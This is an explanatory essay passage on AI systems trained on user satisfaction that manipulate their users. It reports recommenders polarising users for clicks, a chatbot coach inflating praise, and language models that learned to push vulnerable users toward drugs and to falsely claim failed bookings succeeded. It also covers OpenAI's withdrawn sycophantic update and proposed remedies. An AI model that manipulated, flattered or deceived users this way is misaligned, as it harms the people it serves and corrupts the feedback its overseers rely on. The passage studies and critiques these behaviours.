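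Some loss of practice may be acceptable for someone whose memory will decline anyway, if the aid lets them live at home for another year. The more serious danger may be that they give up protective habits, such as leaving the keys on a hook or writing appointments on a calendar, and then the service fails. CrossSense needs Wi-Fi and a monthly payment, and its maker is a small company. Users could keep using the hook and the calendar alongside the glasses, and researchers could test how well people manage when the device is switched off for a day.

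## When a system that aims at benefit changes the person it serves

A system trained on a person's satisfaction can score well by giving them more of what they want, or by changing what they want to something easier to supply. A memory aid may also change its user, by leaving them out of practice at remembering, but it isn't rewarded for doing so.

Suppose a woman uses a chatbot as a writing coach. Each month she rates her latest story out of 10, and the developer trains the chatbot to maximise the sum of her ratings over three months. Under policy A, the chatbot points out weak scenes and her stories get slightly better. Under policy B, it praises everything, and she gradually lowers her standards.

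| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, her ratings | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Policy B, her ratings | 6 | 8 | 9 | 23 |
| Policy B, by her original standards | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |

An optimiser picks B because 23 is more than 20. Her ratings are sincere, since by month three she does think the story deserves a 9. If she were asked a few weeks later whether the coaching was worth her time, her answer would probably favour B too. The problem is visible only in the bottom row, which isn't in any log.

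### Hidden incentives and user tampering

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by modelling its users better or by making them easier to predict. It might change their interests or drive away the people whose clicks are hard to predict.

They call an incentive hidden when exploiting it would improve a system's score but the training method doesn't lead the system to do so. For example, a recommender that learns only from the next click isn't rewarded for making someone more predictable next week. Engineers can reveal such an incentive by accident. The researchers showed this with a program that predicted two random numbers, for which the best guess was always zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them was a mistake, but it made the other easier to predict in the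 next round. With ordinary training, the program learned to guess zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst with the best. Programs could now learn to make the mistake, although the measure of success was the same. In a simulated news recommender, the same addition made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further.

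In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) say "user tampering" occurs when a recommender manipulates people's opinions to increase their long-term engagement. Their definition compares the recommender with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations never affected preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real one is exploiting its influence on preferences.

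In one simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political articles, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Each right-wing article made that user more likely to click on left-wing ones later, up to a ceiling of 75%. The algorithm learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user seldom clicked on but which strengthened the user's existing preference. It then used that stronger preference to get more clicks. It exploited its influence on every type of user except centrists.

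A rough calculation shows why this increases clicks overall. Each right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks, so eight lose 2.4. If those eight raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the ceiling, each later left-wing article would get 0.35 more expected clicks than before, and seven of them would make up the loss.

The researchers built the polarising effect into their simulated users, citing research on social media. Their result shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can discover such an effect and use it without being told to, but not that real feeds polarise people this way.

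One remedy is to model the user's tastes at the start and reward the recommender according to that model instead of actual clicks. This removes the incentive to change the user's tastes, but Kasirzadeh and Evans note that someone who later became interested in politics of their own accord would keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes.

### Estimating and penalising the shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to allow for natural changes in preferences. Before launching a recommender, engineers train a model on records of what people saw and chose, so that it infers each person's preferences and how they develop. They then run the new recommender on simulated users and compare the resulting preferences with a "safe" baseline. The researchers used two baselines, the person's initial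 preferences and the preferences they would develop if they saw random items, as a stand-in for having no recommender.

The distance from a baseline is

$$D = \sum_t E\left[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi}) - \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})\right]$$

where the first term is the value of the item the person chose at step *t*, judged by the preferences the recommender produced, and the second is the value of the same item judged by the baseline preferences. In the writing example, with the woman's original standards as the baseline, policy B has a distance of 0 + 3 + 5 = 8. If policy A leaves her standards alone, its distance is 0. Subtracting λ*D* from each total gives 20 for A and 23 − 8λ for B, so the optimiser switches to A only if λ is above 0.375. A weaker penalty leaves the manipulation profitable.

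In their simulation, the researchers scored each choice by the user's current preferences and by each of the two baselines, and trained the penalised recommenders on the sum of the three scores.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
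| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty earned the most engagement (the first column), but its users' eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. Adding the penalty made that value positive but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising would disagree.

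The penalised recommender's high sum is partly to be expected, since the researchers trained it to maximise that sum. The method still worked when they trained the recommender entirely on the learned model of users, which is a more useful result. The recommender's sum was then 15.52, compared with 3.36 without a penalty. However, the learned model overestimated the sums for manipulative recommenders. Its estimate for the unpenalised long-term recommender was 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33. An engineer relying on these estimates would rank the recommenders correctly but underestimate the harm.

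The simulated users were also designed to have preferences that recommenders could easily pull toward certain points. Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so checking the method outside a simulation would be much harder. Penalising every departure from the baseline also penalises good changes.

### Whose preferences count

The writing coach looks good or bad depending on which version of the woman judges it. Suppose that by month three, policy B has inflated her ratings by five points, capped at 10. If she rerated her first two stories, she would give each a 10.

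| Whose standards count | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at the start | 20 | 15 |
| Hers at the time of each story | 20 | 23 |
| Hers at the end | 20 | 29 |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this choice in general. They write $R_\theta$ for how a person in state of mind θ evaluates what happens. The three ways of judging then add up different quantities:

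$$\text{initial: } \sum_t R_{\theta_0} \qquad \text{current: } \sum_t R_{\theta_t} \qquad \text{final: } \sum_t R_{\theta_H}$$

Each of these objectives can go wrong. The paper's main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new ones. A system that maximises the total score over three or more steps, using the preferences he has at each step, will therefore always convert him. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they add up clicks as they happen.

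Judging by final preferences makes manipulation even easier, because Bob's original objection no longer counts. Converting him is the best policy even with a single step. The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is similar, because people judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery or false confidence has already affected them.

Serving a person's initial preferences can lock them in, though it seems safer. If Bob already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him believing them and pull him back if he starts to doubt. A therapy chatbot that learned a new patient's preferences might encourage the thought patterns the patient came to escape. Serving initial preferences can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet but would hate the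 life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either leaves an incentive for unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious requires a policy to be at least as good as having no system at all, by every set of preferences the person could come to have:

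$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here *EU* is the expected total value, π is the policy and π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of doing nothing. If the woman's stories would have scored 18 without a coach, policy B fails this test, because it scores only 15 by her original standards. But in Bob's case the only policy that passes is to do nothing. The analysis also assumes that the designer knows every state of mind a person could reach and how the person would judge the outcome in each, which nobody does.

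### Which users a model learned to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but the rest, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging them to give in.

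When only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the vulnerable users weren't described as gullible. It is personalisation of a sort, since the model got more approval by treating the two groups differently. The harm would barely show in an average over all users.

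Standard tests also missed the harmful behaviour. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model scored the same as before on published tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding safety examples to the training data, even as 75% of the total, improved test scores but reduced harmful behaviour only a little. The researchers also had a second language model filter harmful conversations out of the training data, with mixed results. In another setting, a chatbot had failed to book a trip, and users rated it poorly if it admitted the error. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, but when trained with the filter it learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

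When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but it shows here that developers can't rely on a model's stated concern for someone's wellbeing.

Another language model simulated the users. The main model, Llama-3-8B, was small by 2024 standards, but larger models from Google's Gemma family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. The finding requires only that a few real people reward harmful encouragement and reveal enough about themselves for a model to tell them apart from other users, so the simulated users need not be typical of real ones.

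### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also saw cases where the model's memory of a user worsened the effects, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

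The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It finished the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

This is weaker evidence about the cause than the simulation, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. But it shows that real users can prefer a model that its developer considers harmful. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help users who come to regret flattery, but not the woman with the writing coach, whose satisfaction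 keeps rising.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Developers have not eliminated sycophancy since then. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including the ones behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model gave more considerations in support of the user than against, with no trend over time. Some plans deserve more support than criticism, so this isn't always flattery, but the models also tended to agree with people and praise them. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, average sycophancy scores rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell back to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

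Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on human approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that this training often makes sycophancy worse, because flawed human feedback can reward agreement over accuracy. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that some earlier work found sycophancy in models before this training, though the result did not hold for OpenAI's models. If some sycophancy comes from the text models first learn from, removing thumbs-up ratings won't eliminate it.

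The largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that risked distorting people's beliefs or value judgements, or leading them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but these were considerably more common when the topic was relationships or lifestyle, and the risk had grown over time. Users rated the riskier conversations higher than average.

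The Decoder reports that in most cases where users later showed signs of having acted on what Claude told them, ratings fell below average, and people wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". But people who had adopted false beliefs kept giving good ratings. Asking for ratings later would therefore catch much of the bad advice but could miss cases where the chatbot had changed what the person believed.

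Other experiments suggest that chatbots also change what people want from one another. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice straight after the conversation, so the effect may have been brief. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect stated in its title, based on a study with 12 sessions over three weeks. If friends seem harder work by comparison, people may rate a flattering chatbot more highly even though it hasn't improved. Personalisation may have effects of its own. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days, and those with personalised models differed in how they sought advice and shared information.

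### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company could also try to change its users' views on purpose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features of ChatGPT or Claude and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers told the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so for eight weeks, but only when the subject came up naturally and at most once per conversation. Other participants used the chatbot without this instruction, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

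| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point change was not statistically significant, and the interval around it runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of participants in the covert group had seen it mention the subject. The researchers added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group never saw a mention. Even among people who received a covert argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained about 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

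Users in the covert group partly noticed. They thought the chatbot was slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might lose more customers even if it changed more minds.

The result is reassuring about political persuasion through a chatbot's instructions, but less so about the writing coach. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, whereas a coach can inflate its praise in every conversation it has. The researchers also deliberately kept the covert instruction restrained and did not train the model to persuade, although such training can make models more persuasive. A model trained on whether people changed their minds might argue better or find more chances to raise the topic.

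A side experiment supports the first concern. Before the main test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view to some and a balanced one to others. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD of that remained three weeks later. When users come to discuss the subject on which a chatbot is biased, the bias can enter the conversation from the start.

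### What the remedies cost

Shortening the period over which a system collects its reward can remove the incentive for slow manipulation. In the writing example, both policies receive a reward of 6 in the first month, so rewarding only that month gives B no advantage. But it also removes the incentive to teach anything that takes longer than a month. Carroll and colleagues add that a short horizon can hide the harms of influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses trust later, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A short horizon also doesn't prevent flattery that is rewarded immediately, as in the Williams study, where simulated users rated the chatbot after only one or two exchanges.

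Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learning programs between groups of users, so that no program stayed with one group long enough to benefit from changing it. This worked in their simple tests but not in the news simulation.

A more selective approach is to deny the system credit only for rewards it gains by changing the person. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) do this by marking part of the world, such as a person's preferences, as "delicate", meaning that it is easy to manipulate and nobody can specify how it ought to be. The system then scores each action by the reward it would earn if the delicate part developed as it would under some default policy. In the writing example, if the default left the woman's standards alone, policy B would score 15 and A would win. A shift penalty, by contrast, still counts the inflated ratings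 and then subtracts something for the change, so a large enough gain in ratings can outweigh the penalty.

In one test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. Taking the long way round earns 1 point. Pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way and gives up the extra 9 points. But if the person happens to fall in, the second agent takes the short path, because the method removes its incentive to cause the change but not its ability to respond to it.

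In a simulated recommender, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. The method is therefore safe only if a system that has no incentive to change people doesn't harm them by accident. It also requires an estimate of how preferences would have developed otherwise, which experiments alone generally can't provide beyond a single step.

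Developers can also reward a system for outcomes it has little power to influence. An editor who knows nothing about the chatbot could grade the woman's stories, and a sleep app could use a sensor instead of asking how rested someone feels. Williams and colleagues similarly point out that paid raters are harder to manipulate than users because the model usually knows nothing about them individually. But the same ignorance makes the system less personal. An editor may mark down the strangeness the woman was aiming for, and a sensor can't detect whether someone stayed up late for a good reason. Independent measures are also slow and expensive, and they are still proxies, so Goodhart's law applies to them too.

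Training a model to resist its users has a different drawback. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that such training can also stop a model from changing its answer when the user is right. If a coach never gave way, even when the writer explained that the narrator is supposed to be unreliable, it would be little better than one that always did.

Outside audits burden the user least. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could regularly send the same questions and look for changes in the answers. That would catch a new political slant but might miss a model that misbehaves with only 2% of people. Auditors would also need to send pairs of messages that are identical except for details about the user, such as signs of loneliness or dependence, and compare the replies. Months of stored memories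 are harder to imitate, so some users would have to volunteer their real histories, giving up some privacy.

### When changing someone is acceptable

None of these methods can distinguish good influence from bad by itself. Carroll and colleagues observe that changing the story behind an example, while keeping the same numbers, can reverse people's judgement of it. If Bob's −100 were a beginner's first month of piano scales and the later 100s were years of playing for pleasure, converting him would look like good teaching.

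Teaching and therapy exist to change people. A good writing coach might raise the woman's standards until she gives her old stories a 4. A therapist may help someone who avoids dogs enjoy having one around. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. They distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them the same.

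One difference is that the patient asked for the change. He may want to avoid dogs today and also want to stop being someone who avoids them. The formal models described here mostly leave out preferences about what to want, which Carroll and colleagues suggest adding. A tool could ask about these preferences at the start, as a therapist does, and treat changes in the agreed direction differently from other changes.

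Consent to the goal doesn't justify every method. A useful test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew how it worked. Therapy with a dog can still succeed when the patient knows why the therapist brought the dog. If the woman learned that her coach praised everything, its praise would mean little to her. The test isn't perfect, since a friend's ordinary encouragement can also lose some of its force when analysed, but it rules out policy B.

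Later approval is a weaker guide, because the influence may have produced it. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations well. Their approval would carry more weight if they gave it after learning how they came to hold those beliefs and hearing the case against them.

The hardest cases arise when a person gives clear instructions and then withdraws them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food because of a medical problem, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Obeying either instruction overrides one of her preferences. She could decide in advance how the assistant should handle a change of mind, for example by having it wait until the next morning and ask her again. The assistant would have to ask neutrally, though, and its developer should not reward it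 for getting either answer.
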